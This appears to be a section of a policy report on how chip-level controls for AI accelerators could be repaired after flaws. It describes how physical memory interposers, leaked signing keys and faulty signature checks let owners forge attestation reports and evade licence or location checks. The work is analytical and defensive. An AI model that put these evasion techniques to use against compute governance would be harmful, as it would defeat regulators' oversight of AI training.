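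Both cases involved products that gave a lasting secret to any machine that passed its check. A regulator who only reads reports has less to lose from one bad machine. But a false report about a past training run does lasting harm, much as a stolen master key does, because fixing the chip later cannot show what it was doing before the fix.

### Physical attacks on server memory

Intel could fix ÆPIC Leak with microcode, but not the three attacks that researchers published in autumn 2025. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a server's processor and its memory and gives the attacker access to the data passing between them. Two, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on Intel servers with older DDR4 memory. The third, TEE.fail, extended WireTap to servers with current DDR5 memory, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the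 general term for technologies such as SGX and TDX.

The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory, but these servers always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. Someone who watches the encrypted data for long enough can recognise repeated values and use them to work out a secret. Intel gave SGX weaker encryption on servers than on PCs so that it could protect a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

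In *Poster*, a 2026 summary of the TEE.fail work, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report that they built their equipment for less than $1,000 using second-hand parts, while earlier research had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines that had Intel's best status, and could then sign reports for software that had no protection. They also extracted signing keys from a program inside one of AMD's protected virtual machines.

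NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have their own attestation, which is supposed to assure customers that the GPU is protecting their models and data from the server's operator. Chuang and colleagues got around it without extracting a key from a GPU. Once they could forge the host computer's report, they could present a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. They then ran AI workloads without the protections the two reports described.

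A valid GPU report therefore shows that some genuine GPU has the right firmware, but not that this GPU is doing the work in question. The verifier was relying on the host's report for evidence of that. An owner who can forge host reports might keep a few correctly updated GPUs to answer the regulator's messages while the flawed ones do the computing. A regulator could make this harder by keeping a register of every chip and demanding a report from each one.

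Intel responded that TEE.fail did not change its view that such physical attacks are "out of scope", meaning its security promises do not cover them. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it did not plan any mitigation. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change how current processors encrypt memory.

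The makers' position suits a bank that rents a server from a large cloud company, because the company's guards and locks keep strangers away from the memory. It helps a regulator less, because those guards work for the chip's owner.

### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a bug

If the bug is an ordinary one, a chip that still runs version 7 reports version 7, and the verifier can reject it. But an owner who has the chip's attestation key can write a report for version 8, sign it and pass all six steps while the chip runs version 7 or anything else. The TEE.fail researchers signed a report with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified at Intel's highest level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, which builds on these technologies. A careful verifier would have caught this by comparing the measurements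 with its list, but a forger can copy acceptable values from any uncompromised machine.

Publishing a fix does not solve this, because an owner who can fake proof of the update doesn't need to install it. If the key leaked through a flaw in the circuits, an owner who did install the update could extract the new key the same way. The remaining options are to revoke the key or replace the chip.

The TEE.fail researchers built a bot that signed false reports with a genuine key. Intel had to revoke the key, and it asked verifiers to download a revocation list dated after 2 pm on 9 November 2025, 12 days after the attack became public. Verifiers that kept using a saved copy of the old list would still accept the bot's reports, as the sample checking tool supplied with the bot did.

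Intel knew which key to revoke because the researchers had publicized what they could do with it. A smuggler or a government would use a stolen key secretly, to sign reports that looked like any others. SGX's older attestation scheme made misuse especially hard to notice. To protect users' privacy, its signatures could show that a report came from a processor in a group without identifying which one. A verifier therefore could not tell whether a thousand reports came from a thousand chips or from one stolen key. A regulator that wanted to count chips could not allow this kind of privacy.

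Revocation can also hurt innocent owners. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post on Intel's forum, a user called Elod asked how a company could trust a second-hand processor, since a previous owner might have copied its key months or years earlier. If Intel found and revoked that key, the machine would still work, but its new owner could no longer use it to prove anything about it to an outsider. The Ritual engineer's essay describes a factory reset that gives an Intel server a new identity. This would help an honest buyer who resets the machine and then keeps it locked away, but a dishonest owner could also reset it and then extract the new key.

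### Vouching for whoever holds the machine

Most responses to TEE.fail have tried to establish who controls a server, since attestation alone does not show this. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) proposed a format for signed statements that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud company. A verifier could then demand both a valid attestation report and a statement from an owner it trusts. Intel has released a first tool for the scheme, but according to Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, this version only extracts machines' identities, a step towards producing the signed statements.

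A project called Proof of Cloud instead relies on human witnesses to confirm that a provider controls a given piece of hardware. The project also plans cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring, but the Ritual engineer reports that only the witness checks are operating so far and that checking each processor by hand does not scale. Other systems now keep lists of individual processors known to be in secure places. According to the essay, every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could join by some means beyond attestation or added such a restriction afterwards.

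These measures suit a regulator who trusts the cloud company and wants to be sure that its chips have not gone elsewhere. They help much less when the regulator distrusts the owner, because a cheating owner would sign a false statement about its own building. An outside inspector would have to vouch for the machines instead, and return often enough to notice a brief physical attack such as TEE.fail, which takes about 15 minutes according to the essay.

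### The cost of attacking many chips

An owner who wants to evade a rule on large-scale training has to defeat the control on thousands of chips. The total cost of doing so on *N* chips is roughly

*F* + *cN*

where *F* is the one-off cost of finding the flaw and developing the attack, and *c* is the cost of repeating the attack on one more chip. The second figure includes labour, lost running time and the price of any chips that the attack ruins.

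A flaw is class-wide if *c* is close to zero once somebody understands the flaw. *c* is much larger if a technician has to attach equipment to each machine. Petrie and Aarne want their design to block attacks that leave the hardware untouched, because these scale easily. For physical attacks, they think it is enough for some purposes to ensure that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed, which a tamper-evident enclosure might achieve.

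Suppose a class-wide flaw costs $5 million to find and $1 per chip to exploit, while a physical attack costs $200,000 to develop and $2,000 per chip to carry out.

| Number of chips | Class-wide flaw | Physical attack on each chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5.0 million | $0.4 million |
| 2,400 | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| 20,000 | $5.0 million | $40.2 million |
| 100,000 | $5.1 million | $200.2 million |

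The physical attack is cheaper for small numbers of chips, but at 20,000 chips it costs eight times as much as the class-wide flaw. Even so, the $40.2 million total is only $2,010 per chip, or 34 days of revenue at $2.50 an hour. An owner who would otherwise lose the use of the chips might pay that. Cost alone would deter such an owner only if *c* were large compared with the chip's value. Physical work on thousands of machines also takes time and many people, so a covert attacker may fear exposure more than the expense.

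With attestation, *N* is the number of keys the owner has to steal, which may be far smaller than the number of chips. If the verifier cannot tell one machine's reports from another's, a single stolen key may be enough, however large the cluster is. If the verifier requires a separately signed report from each registered chip, the owner needs a key for each one. TEE.fail took its keys from host processors, and one host usually serves several accelerators. The earlier cluster of 20,000 accelerators had only 2,500 servers. So an attack that someone has to carry out by hand on each machine can be almost as damaging as a class-wide flaw if the verifier keeps poor records.

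### When to stop accepting the old version

A verifier also has to decide when to start rejecting the flawed firmware. Intel warns that declaring machines out of date immediately could "deny service to a large percentage" of users who have not yet updated, so it recommends a grace period.

Going by the delays that van Schaik and colleagues measured, if a regulator rejected old versions on the day a flaw became public, the owners of half of the median maker's models would have no update to install for at least 52 days. An operator whose 20,000 accelerators sat idle for 52 days would lose $62 million, at $1.2 million a day. But if the regulator waited 52 days before rejecting old versions, a dishonest owner could use the flaw for nearly all of a 60-day training run.

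Intel has allowed increasingly long delays. It publishes the lists that verifiers use to judge versions, and it keeps an old list valid for a period after issuing a new one. Beekman (2025) writes in *Act now* that this overlap used to be at most six weeks, but grew to six months for a recovery in March 2024 and to 12 months for one that November. Beekman's employer, Fortanix, sells products for this market and had complained to Intel that verifiers could not tell the lists apart. A cloud provider could therefore put off updates for a year without its customers being able to tell. In April 2025 Intel began publishing numbers that let verifiers identify the newest list.

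Verifiers can now ask Intel for the newest list, but by default they get the year-old one. Those that rely on the default will keep accepting machines without the February 2026 fixes until 10 February 2027. In April 2026 the default list was three recoveries behind. A regulator who adopted a manufacturer's default would also adopt the grace period the manufacturer chose for its commercial customers.

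Strict verifiers have problems too. In May 2025, those that had asked for the newest list received one with a mistaken requirement. Scott_R_Intel, another moderator on Intel's forum, explained in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that the list required microcode delivered through new start-up firmware, when a patch loaded by the operating system should have been enough. As a result, owners who had done everything necessary could not get the best rating. Old machines can also lose their status permanently. Intel explains that once it stops servicing a processor, the first new list after that date gives the processor no positive result, whether or not anyone has found a flaw in it. The rule is cautious because nobody is looking for flaws in the processor any more, but a regulator who applied it to licences would force honest owners to retire working chips.

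A regulator could count the deadline for each model from the day its maker publishes the update. This would spare owners who are waiting for a supplier, but it would leave the slowest makers' machines exposed the longest, and owners who wanted to keep a flaw would have a reason to buy from those makers.

The Secret Network applied stricter rules to new computers than to existing ones. It blocked all new computers for 29 days, then readmitted processor types that did not have the flaw, and planned to readmit the affected types once attestation could confirm that they had the new microcode. This quickly kept more vulnerable computers from joining without shutting down the network. But computers that had joined before the freeze did not have to pass attestation again, and the vulnerable ones among them already had the master key.

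## Signing keys and the update channel as targets

Nearly every repair described so far depends on a signature. The manufacturer signs new firmware, or a certificate for a new attestation key, and chips and verifiers accept it because the signature is valid. Someone who could produce the same signature could also remove the licence check from every chip of a model, or shut all of those chips down. Anyone who obtains the signing key or bypasses the signature check can therefore alter any control that the manufacturer can repair after sale.

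### What a chip checks before it accepts an update

A chip makes much the same checks on an update as secure boot makes at start-up. The public key must match the hash in the fuses, the signature must be valid, and the version number must not be below the stored minimum. The update must also be for that model of chip.

These checks establish only that someone with access to the signing key signed the file, not what the firmware does, whether the company meant to release it, or whether someone forced the company to sign it. NVIDIA's unrestricted RTX 3060 driver passed because NVIDIA had signed it.

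Update signing can fail in three ways. An outsider can obtain the signing key, a flaw in the signature check can let forged files through, or the authorised signer can misuse the key.

### The Boot Guard keys leaked from MSI

In early April 2023, intruders broke into MSI, a Taiwanese hardware maker. MSI did not pay the ransom, and a few weeks later the intruders began posting the stolen data, according to Duo's *Intel BootGuard, Firmware Signing Keys Found in MSI Data Leak*. Matrosov and Pagani (2025) report in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* that the intruders took 1.5 terabytes of source code, databases and secret keys. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) counts firmware signing keys for 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 166, although Duo gives the second figure as 116.

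Boot Guard checks the first firmware that a PC or server runs. The machine's maker generates a root key pair and burns a hash of the public key into fuses in the chipset. The root key signs a file containing the hash of a second public key, and the second key signs a file containing the hash of the first block of start-up firmware. If only the second key leaks, the maker can in principle use the root key to approve a replacement, but the MSI leak contained both private keys.

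Anyone with these keys can sign altered firmware that an affected machine will accept as genuine. Binarly's *Dissecting Intel’s Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* (2023) reports that outside researchers did this on an MSI device. In the earlier cost formula, *F* + *cN*, a leaked key reduces *F* to little more than the cost of a download and *c* to nearly zero.

MSI could use new keys in new products, but it could not change the fused hash in machines it had already sold. Binarly wrote in 2023 that revoking such a key "can take years" or be impossible by design, depending on the product. In October 2025, Matrosov and Pagani told firmware developers that current machines were still vulnerable because nobody could change the hash.

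Rollback protection does not help against a stolen signing key, because the thief can give altered firmware any version number. The thief might choose a number higher than the manufacturer will ever reach. If the chip then raised its minimum accepted version to match, it would reject the manufacturer's genuine fixes.

A leaked key does more damage when several companies use it. Binarly found that a Boot Guard key from an earlier leak at a company that builds Lenovo computers was also in use on machines from Supermicro and Intel itself. Intel said that machine makers are supposed to generate these keys themselves, but that some had shipped products with example keys from its reference code. An AI server company could make the same mistake with sample keys from a chip manufacturer.

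Keys can also leak without a break-in. Matrosov and Pagani report that in March 2025 Binarly learned that Boot Guard keys from Clevo, a laptop maker, were in a firmware update package that also contained user manuals. They recommend hardware security modules, which sign files without revealing the key.

Another leak, PKfail, was much easier to repair. It involved the platform key, the top key in UEFI Secure Boot. Makers including Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro had shipped machines with test keys labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and the private half of one key was in a public code repository from January to June 2023. About 10 per cent of the 80,000 firmware images that Binarly examined contained test keys. After Binarly published the problem in 2024, makers started using proper keys, and by October 2025 the company had found almost no vulnerable firmware from that year. The platform key is in rewritable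 storage, so an ordinary firmware update can replace it on machines already sold, provided their owners install the update.

### EntrySign and AMD's faulty signature check

A flawed signature check can accept forged updates even if the signing key stays secret. Google researchers found such a flaw, which they called EntrySign, in how AMD processors verify microcode updates.

A chip usually verifies a signature on a file's hash, so the check is secure only if nobody can make a different file with the same hash. AMD made a design mistake, as the Clipper chip's designers did with its short checksum, by calculating the hash with CMAC. That function is meant for authenticating messages between parties who share a secret key, and it is not a safe hash once somebody knows the key. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that every processor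 needed the same key, so extracting it from one would compromise all the others. Google's researchers then noticed that the key in an old processor was an example from a NIST publication, and that AMD had reused it for several generations. With the key, they could make processors accept microcode that AMD had never signed.

Google's first advisory (Openwall, 2025) listed AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors as affected. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) adds Zen 5, so the flaw affected every generation since Zen appeared in 2017. An attacker needs administrator rights on the machine, which its owner already has. Altered microcode can change what an instruction does. Matrosov and Pagani give the example of a random-number instruction that always returns 4. If a licence check relied on that instruction, the owner could reuse one licence repeatedly.

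Google told AMD about the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December. Google waited until 3 February 2025, 131 days after its report, to disclose the flaw publicly, and held back the details and tools for another month. But the embargo had already broken by 21 January, when a Google researcher pointed out that the computer maker ASUS had listed the fix on a public support page.

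According to the official description on Tenable's *CVE-2024-56161* page, the faulty check is in the processor's ROM. AMD could still correct its behaviour because a separate security processor starts before the main cores. New firmware for that processor installs a replacement check with a proper hash function before the main cores can accept any microcode. The ROM still contains the old check, so the firmware must install the replacement each time the machine starts.

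The replacement comes in start-up firmware from the machine's maker, and an operating system cannot supply it alone. Owners who don't install that firmware keep the flaw and lose access to later fixes, because AMD's newer microcode uses a signature format that the old check cannot verify. According to Ubuntu, unrepaired machines can load no microcode newer than the release of 27 October 2025. On an older operating system, trying to load newer microcode can return the processor to the much older version in its start-up firmware. In April 2026, 14 months after Google published the flaw, only Ubuntu's newest release could handle the change properly.

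An owner who wanted to forge microcode would accept those losses. AMD can repair the check for owners who cooperate, but a regulator would have to rely on attestation to identify the old firmware that others still run.

### Replacing Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates

Microsoft planned the replacement of its Secure Boot certificates and had known the deadline for 15 years. The certificates are trust anchors, which machines accept without further proof. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*, the machine's maker usually owns the platform key. Below it are "key enrollment keys", some of them Microsoft's, whose holders can change the lists of allowed and forbidden software.

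Microsoft issued the Secure Boot certificates in 2011. Two expired on 24 and 27 June 2026, according to Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 and 10 June updates push Secure Boot certificates*, and another was due to expire in October. The expiry affects all Windows systems released since 2012 except the Copilot+ PCs of 2025, according to a Microsoft notice on the website of itelio, an IT company. That must be hundreds of millions of machines.

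Machines without the new certificates still start. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices*, they work normally but enter a "degraded security state" in which they stop receiving new protections for the start-up process. Under offline licensing, by contrast, a chip halts when its licence expires.

Microsoft delivered the new certificates through its monthly Windows updates, according to its *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026). It began in January 2026 with device models where it was confident the change would work, and added others as evidence of successful updates came in. Some machines first needed new firmware from their makers, according to iTnews' *Windows Secure Boot certificates expire in June, Microsoft warns*. Machines running versions of Windows that no longer get updates did not receive the certificates unless their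 owners had joined an extended support programme.

The rollout did not reach every machine by the deadline. On 29 June, Microsoft published guidance for owners whose machines could not take the update. Two weeks later, Collins (2026) reported in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* that Microsoft had stopped offering the update to some Windows 11 PCs because it failed on them. Some older machines that their makers no longer update may never be able to install the certificates.

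Microsoft's *Updates and announcements* (2026), a log of the certificate rollout up to July, lists guides, scripts and question sessions but not the number of machines updated. On 31 October, four months after the first old certificates expired, Windows Forum's *How to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates in Windows* (2026) still advised users to check whether they had the new ones, so the rollout was evidently unfinished.

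The update channel also depends on certificates that let machines recognise the update servers. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* warns that some of these certificates for Windows Update will expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027. Most machines will get replacements automatically, but some versions of Windows will need an administrator's help. A machine that misses the change could lose its connection to the service that delivers its other fixes.

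Microsoft had favourable conditions because the certificates were in rewritable storage, one company coordinated the work, and few owners had a reason to resist. There are far fewer AI chips, and most have professional operators, so a similar change might go faster if the owners cooperated. But if a chip's only trust anchor is a hash in its fuses and the design has no spare slot for another, the manufacturer cannot replace that anchor.

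### Signature algorithms fixed in boot ROM

Manufacturers may also have to replace their signature algorithms. Most firmware signatures rely on RSA or elliptic curves. A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate the secret key from the public key, so a forger would not need to steal it. Petrie and Aarne want chip-level controls to use quantum-resistant signatures, and note that AI might speed up progress in quantum computing.

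A boot ROM contains code for only one or a few signature algorithms, and often relies on a circuit built for them. The manufacturer can add a quantum-resistant check to later firmware, but someone who can forge the old type of signature can load a different bootloader and never reach that check. Changing the key does not help, because the new key would still use the old algorithm. Spare fuses can hold the hash of a new key but not the code for a new algorithm, and that code is usually too large for ROM patch memory.

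Quantum-resistant signatures are also larger. ML-DSA, the main standard NIST published for them in 2024, has signatures of 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve scheme. A start-up process designed for the smaller signatures may not have enough memory for the larger ones.

PC and server firmware makers have only begun to prepare. Matrosov and Pagani describe discussions and a few trial versions, and expect updating every component to take years. They quote Phil Venables, a former head of security at Google Cloud, who warned that companies might already be too late, even with seven to ten years to go.

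A chip's long life uses up much of that time. Suppose that in 2027 a manufacturer starts designing a chip whose boot ROM supports only the old signatures. If it sells the chip from 2029 to 2031 and owners use each one for six years, the last ones will run until 2037, ten years after the design began.

A designer can avoid this by putting both kinds of algorithm in the ROM and requiring a valid signature of each kind, so that the chip is safe as long as either algorithm remains unbroken. This is sensible because researchers have had less time to look for weaknesses in the newer algorithms, and a mistake in one of them would be just as permanent.

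### NVIDIA's objection to a kill switch

An authorised signer can misuse a key without any theft or technical flaw. A government might order a manufacturer to sign firmware that disables a rival country's chips, or a dishonest employee might sign firmware that omits the licence check. The chips would accept the firmware in both cases. The manufacturer could later sign a correction, if it were willing and the chips still worked, but nobody could restore any fuses that the firmware had blown. If the manufacturer were responsible for the misuse, owners would have nobody else to sign a correction.

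In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argues against building kill switches and backdoors into chips. He calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compares it to a dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. NVIDIA's GPUs are used in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar, and Reber expects that a mechanism that could stop them would attract hostile states and damage trust in American technology. He argues that good security uses several layers so that no single failure is fatal. For monitoring and patching, he prefers optional software that customers run with their knowledge and consent.

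Flaws in circuits or boot ROM can fairly be called permanent, as the Switch and iPhone flaws showed. The Clipper chip, which Reber cites, is weaker evidence of danger to users because its best-known flaw did not harm them.

Optional software cannot restrain an owner who declines to run it. In November 2026, NVIDIA went further and required neoclouds outside the United States to use its location tool. NVIDIA also already holds the keys that sign its GPUs' firmware, and it could use them to add a restriction to any chip whose owner installs its updates. So even if a kill switch is rejected, someone still has to decide who should control those keys.

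Defenders of chip-level controls respond partly by proposing to limit what the controls can do. Petrie and colleagues concede that a worldwide system of AI chip controls would have "significant potential for abuse", but argue that a version that only verifies claims would give states no new coercive power. They would also keep the mechanism that disables a chip after tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

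Publishing the design would let outsiders check it for back doors, but Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that this alone would satisfy a suspicious state. They point to speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, in ways that were hard to spot. Rival states could design the guarantee processor together and justify each choice to one another. Each bloc could also supply its own processor, with the chip locking if the processors' outputs differ. A single sabotaged processor could then stop the chip, so Aarne and Petrie suggest using three processors and following the majority.

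States could also agree on some uses of a chip that no later update could forbid. This would protect owners from abusive rules, but the firmware that guaranteed those uses could not be revoked, so nobody could fix a flaw in it on a chip whose owner refused the update.

These safeguards address Reber's concern about abuse better than the concern about permanence. Open review may find more mistakes before the chips are made, but it does not make the remaining ones easier to fix.

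### Requiring several approvals

The guarantee-processor proposal, known as flexHEG, would also divide the power to sign updates. Each chip would store the public keys of *n* approvers, such as major states or groups of states, and accept an update only if at least *k* of them had signed the new firmware's hash. A small change within agreed limits could need fewer signatures than a complete new version. An update could also change the list of approvers.

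A thief then needs *k* secret keys to forge an update, while *n* − *k* + 1 approvers can block one by refusing to sign. The table shows this trade-off for five approvers when a thief has a 5 per cent chance of obtaining each key during the chip's life and each approver has a 90 per cent chance of signing an urgent fix in time, independently of the others.

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief obtains enough keys | Refusals needed to block a fix | Chance that an urgent fix passes |
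|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 5 | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3 | 99% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1 | 59% |

In practice the approvers would not be independent. If they all bought the same signing equipment, one flaw could expose several keys, and allied states might withhold approval together. A high threshold also wouldn't help against a flaw like EntrySign, because a faulty check could accept five forged signatures as easily as one.

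The scheme also requires the factory to put the right public keys into each chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. With only 100 altered devices, it would be about 10 per cent.

Aarne and Petrie focus on a version in which every approver must sign. They expect major states to insist on a veto, because without one, the others could outvote a state and, for example, slow down a type of chip that it mainly uses. With a veto, new rules can be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. If one approver lost its key, nobody could approve any further update, even one removing that approver from the list.

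The veto is especially troublesome when a flaw needs an urgent fix. An approver may block the fix because it has honest doubts about it or because it is exploiting the flaw. The approvers have to examine the fix to judge it, so they all learn of the flaw before any chip is repaired. An approver that wanted to exploit the flaw could gain time by asking for a longer review.

A chip could not enforce a lower approval threshold for security fixes alone, because fixes and new rules both arrive as firmware and the chip cannot distinguish them. If fixes needed only three of five approvers, any three could label a new restriction as a fix and impose it on the other two.

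Forced updates increase the harm that someone who controls signing could do. In Aarne and Petrie's design, each firmware version expires after a set time, perhaps one month at first and eventually three, and a chip locks if it has not installed a newer version by then. One approver could therefore shut down every chip by refusing to sign the next update. Aarne and Petrie think this would be especially dangerous if that approver had found a way around the control on its own chips, since only its rivals would lose their computing power.

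One proposal is to let some of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current firmware version. This would avoid a shutdown, but if the dispute were about a security fix, the chips would keep running the flawed firmware.

An approver could also abuse extensions by agreeing to a stricter version, then secretly signing an extension of the old one for some of its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with only three approvers, two could use their majority to force concessions from the third. Attestation could show which version each chip was running, except on chips that a state claimed to have lost in transit.

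Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions, though they leave the details to further research. The approvers' keys would then depend on the same kind of processor as the chips, so a serious flaw in it could expose both.

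## Designs that make a control easier to repair

Designers largely determine how repairable a control will be before the first chip is made, when they decide which parts to put in circuits, in firmware or on a separate board. They can make more of the control replaceable so that flaws can be fixed later, or accept that it will never change and add enough redundancy that a single flaw does not defeat it.

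### A small fixed core

A bug in boot ROM stays in every chip already made, so designers can put as little code there as possible. At a minimum, the boot ROM has to verify the signature and version number of the next stage and then start it. The licence check, the location check and the usage meter can go into signed firmware, which the manufacturer can correct after sale.

The boot ROM flaws in the Switch and the iPhone both involved USB, which the boot ROM supported so that a technician could reload the firmware of a device that would not start. Leaving USB out of the boot ROM would have prevented both flaws but made a failed update much harder to undo. Designers who shrink the boot ROM therefore need another way to restore damaged firmware.

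A small core is also easier to verify formally, but this design depends more on the signing key, which protects nearly the whole control.

### The guarantee processor and reprogrammable logic

The flexHEG design also makes the critical part smaller, but moves it off the accelerator. Accelerators are huge and their designs are secret, so outsiders can't easily check or correct them. Petrie and Aarne argue that a separate guarantee processor could be simpler, and that its makers could publish its design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets.

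In the most fully developed version of this design, the guarantee processor controls an "interlock", a point that all data and instructions must pass through to enter or leave the accelerator. The processor can inspect this traffic, block it, or encrypt it so that only approved chips can read it. This does not require knowledge of the accelerator's internal workings. If a rule turns out to have a loophole, engineers can fix it in the guarantee processor's firmware without changing the accelerator's, and they can use the same fix for several makes of accelerator.

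The guarantee processor's own circuits still could not be changed after manufacture, unless its makers used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). Engineers set an FPGA's logic by loading a file after the chip is made, so they can correct many circuit errors by loading a new file. Petrie and Aarne recommend FPGAs mainly for trust rather than ease of repair. States could audit the configuration publicly and check the chip's regular structure for hidden changes. They could also load different but equivalent configurations, so that a saboteur would not know which part of the chip to alter. In an earlier report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues ask whether there is any good reason not to use three FPGAs that vote on each decision.

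One reason might be speed, since FPGAs are slower and bulkier than dedicated circuits that do the same job, and the interlock has to keep up with the accelerator. An H100 can exchange about 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of this would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power, and encrypting its memory traffic 11 per cent. Dedicated encryption circuits might do better. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that customers would tolerate a cost increase of 1 or 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances and 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation. Ansari notes that nobody has yet published an answer to how routing everything through a guarantee processor would affect performance.

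The FPGA's configuration file also gives attackers a new target. The FPGA must check the file's signature with a fixed circuit, so a flaw in that circuit would be as permanent as one in boot ROM.

A separate processor is also easier to leave out. Someone who diverts accelerators before the factory adds the guarantee processors gets unrestricted chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest cryptographically pairing each accelerator with one guarantee processor, so that the accelerator won't run without that processor. But the accelerator would have to enforce the pairing, which puts part of the control back into the chip that is hardest to repair.

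### Replaceable modules

If the control is on a plug-in module, the owner can replace faulty hardware without discarding an expensive accelerator. Petrie and Aarne consider two parts that data centres already replace.

A control could be placed in the server management module or the network card. Under a standard called DC-SCM, the management module is a removable card that holds the baseboard management controller, so an operator can replace it, for example for security reasons, without replacing the motherboard. The module can already read information such as the server's power use. The network card carries data between servers. Modern network cards have their own processors and encryption circuits, and Amazon already fits its own cards to NVIDIA's NVL72 systems, which shows that a company other than NVIDIA can supply this part.

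With one module per server, the 20,000-accelerator cluster in the earlier examples would need 2,500 replacements. If each took 20 minutes, the work would take about 830 person-hours, which a team of ten could finish in about two weeks.

However, modules far enough from the accelerator to be easy to replace can monitor less of its activity. The management module is not on the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. The network card's traffic shows only what leaves the server. An H100 can move about 3,000 gigabytes a second to and from its own memory and 900 to neighbouring accelerators, but only 128 over the connection that leads to the network. The card can also read the accelerator's memory directly, though Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might falsify those readings before they reach it.

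If a technician can remove a broken module, an owner who wants to run the accelerator without the module can remove it too. Sealing the module in a tamper-proof enclosure would prevent this but also make the module harder to replace.

### Pay-television smart cards

Satellite broadcasters have replaced broken security modules on a very large scale. They scrambled their programmes and gave each subscriber a smart card, a plastic card with a small processor, to insert in the receiver. Kuhn's *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems* describes several such systems, including VideoCrypt, in which the card had to calculate a new 60-bit value every 2.5 seconds for the receiver to unscramble the picture. When pirates learned to copy or alter the cards, the broadcaster could send subscribers cards with a new design without replacing the receivers.

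The American broadcaster DirecTV started its service in 1994 and by about 2002 was introducing its fourth generation of cards. According to Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again*, DirecTV planned to distribute more than 15 million of them within six months. Each card cost less than $10, and a DirecTV executive put the cost of the whole exchange at "several tens of millions of dollars". DirecTV used an on-screen message to tell customers to change their cards. It would then turn off the old signal, so anyone still using an old card, whether a paying customer or a pirate, would lose programmes.

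DirecTV also attacked the pirate cards remotely between card exchanges. In January 2001 it sent a satellite signal that permanently disabled thousands of them, according to The Register (2001), which cited sources among the pirates. Some viewers had been using hacked cards for four years by then, so even a broadcaster that could both exchange cards and disable pirate cards remotely could take a long time to recover.

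Kuhn concludes that designers of such systems must plan for routine recovery from the start, including key changes and the exchange of modules. He expects pirates to reverse-engineer any security chip within weeks if they see a million dollars in it, and advises against storing a secret shared by every card. He also shows how to avoid replacing all the cards after a break-in. The broadcaster creates 300 keys, arranged in ten rows of 30, and gives each card one key from every row. If pirates extract the keys from 20 cards, the broadcaster stops using those keys. A genuine card still works if at least one of its ten keys remains secret. The share of cards that have lost all ten is

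(1 − (1 − 1/30)^20)^10 ≈ 0.08 per cent.

For 15 million cards, that means replacing about 12,600. A regulator could distribute licences to AI chips with a similar scheme.

A television receiver needs fresh values from its card for every new programme, so removing the card leaves the viewer with a scrambled picture. An AI accelerator, by contrast, can keep computing with data its owner already has after someone removes its governance module. The owner would have to accept a corrected module only if the chip also depended on something the module kept supplying, such as a licence.

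### Spare firmware slots

Operators delay updates partly because a failed one can leave a machine unable to start. Designers can reduce this risk by giving the chip two places to store its firmware. A chip running version 7 from the first slot can then install version 8 in the second, and return to version 7 if version 8 fails to start.

1. The chip writes version 8 into the second slot and verifies its signature. Version 7 stays where it is.
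2. The chip restarts from the second slot, with a timer running.
3. If version 8 starts correctly, it stops the timer and marks itself as working.
4. If the timer runs out first, the chip restarts with version 7.
5. Once version 8 has worked for an agreed period, the chip raises its stored minimum version to 8, and version 7 can no longer start.

The extra memory costs little. But during the trial, an owner who prefers version 7 can cut the power at the right moment and make version 8 appear to have failed. The chip then returns to the flawed version, and the owner can repeat this indefinitely. Removing step 4 would prevent this, but an honest operator would lose the protection against a bad update.

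A better fallback for a chip-level control is a small recovery program that can install firmware but cannot enable the computing units. After a failed update, the chip would stop computing but could still be repaired, and an owner would gain nothing by faking a failure. However, an honest operator would lose computing time until a working version arrived. If version 8 failed on every chip of a given model, a whole cluster of those chips would sit idle, whereas the two-slot design would have let it keep running on version 7. The recovery program would also need to be very reliable, because the chip would have to keep accepting it after every later update.

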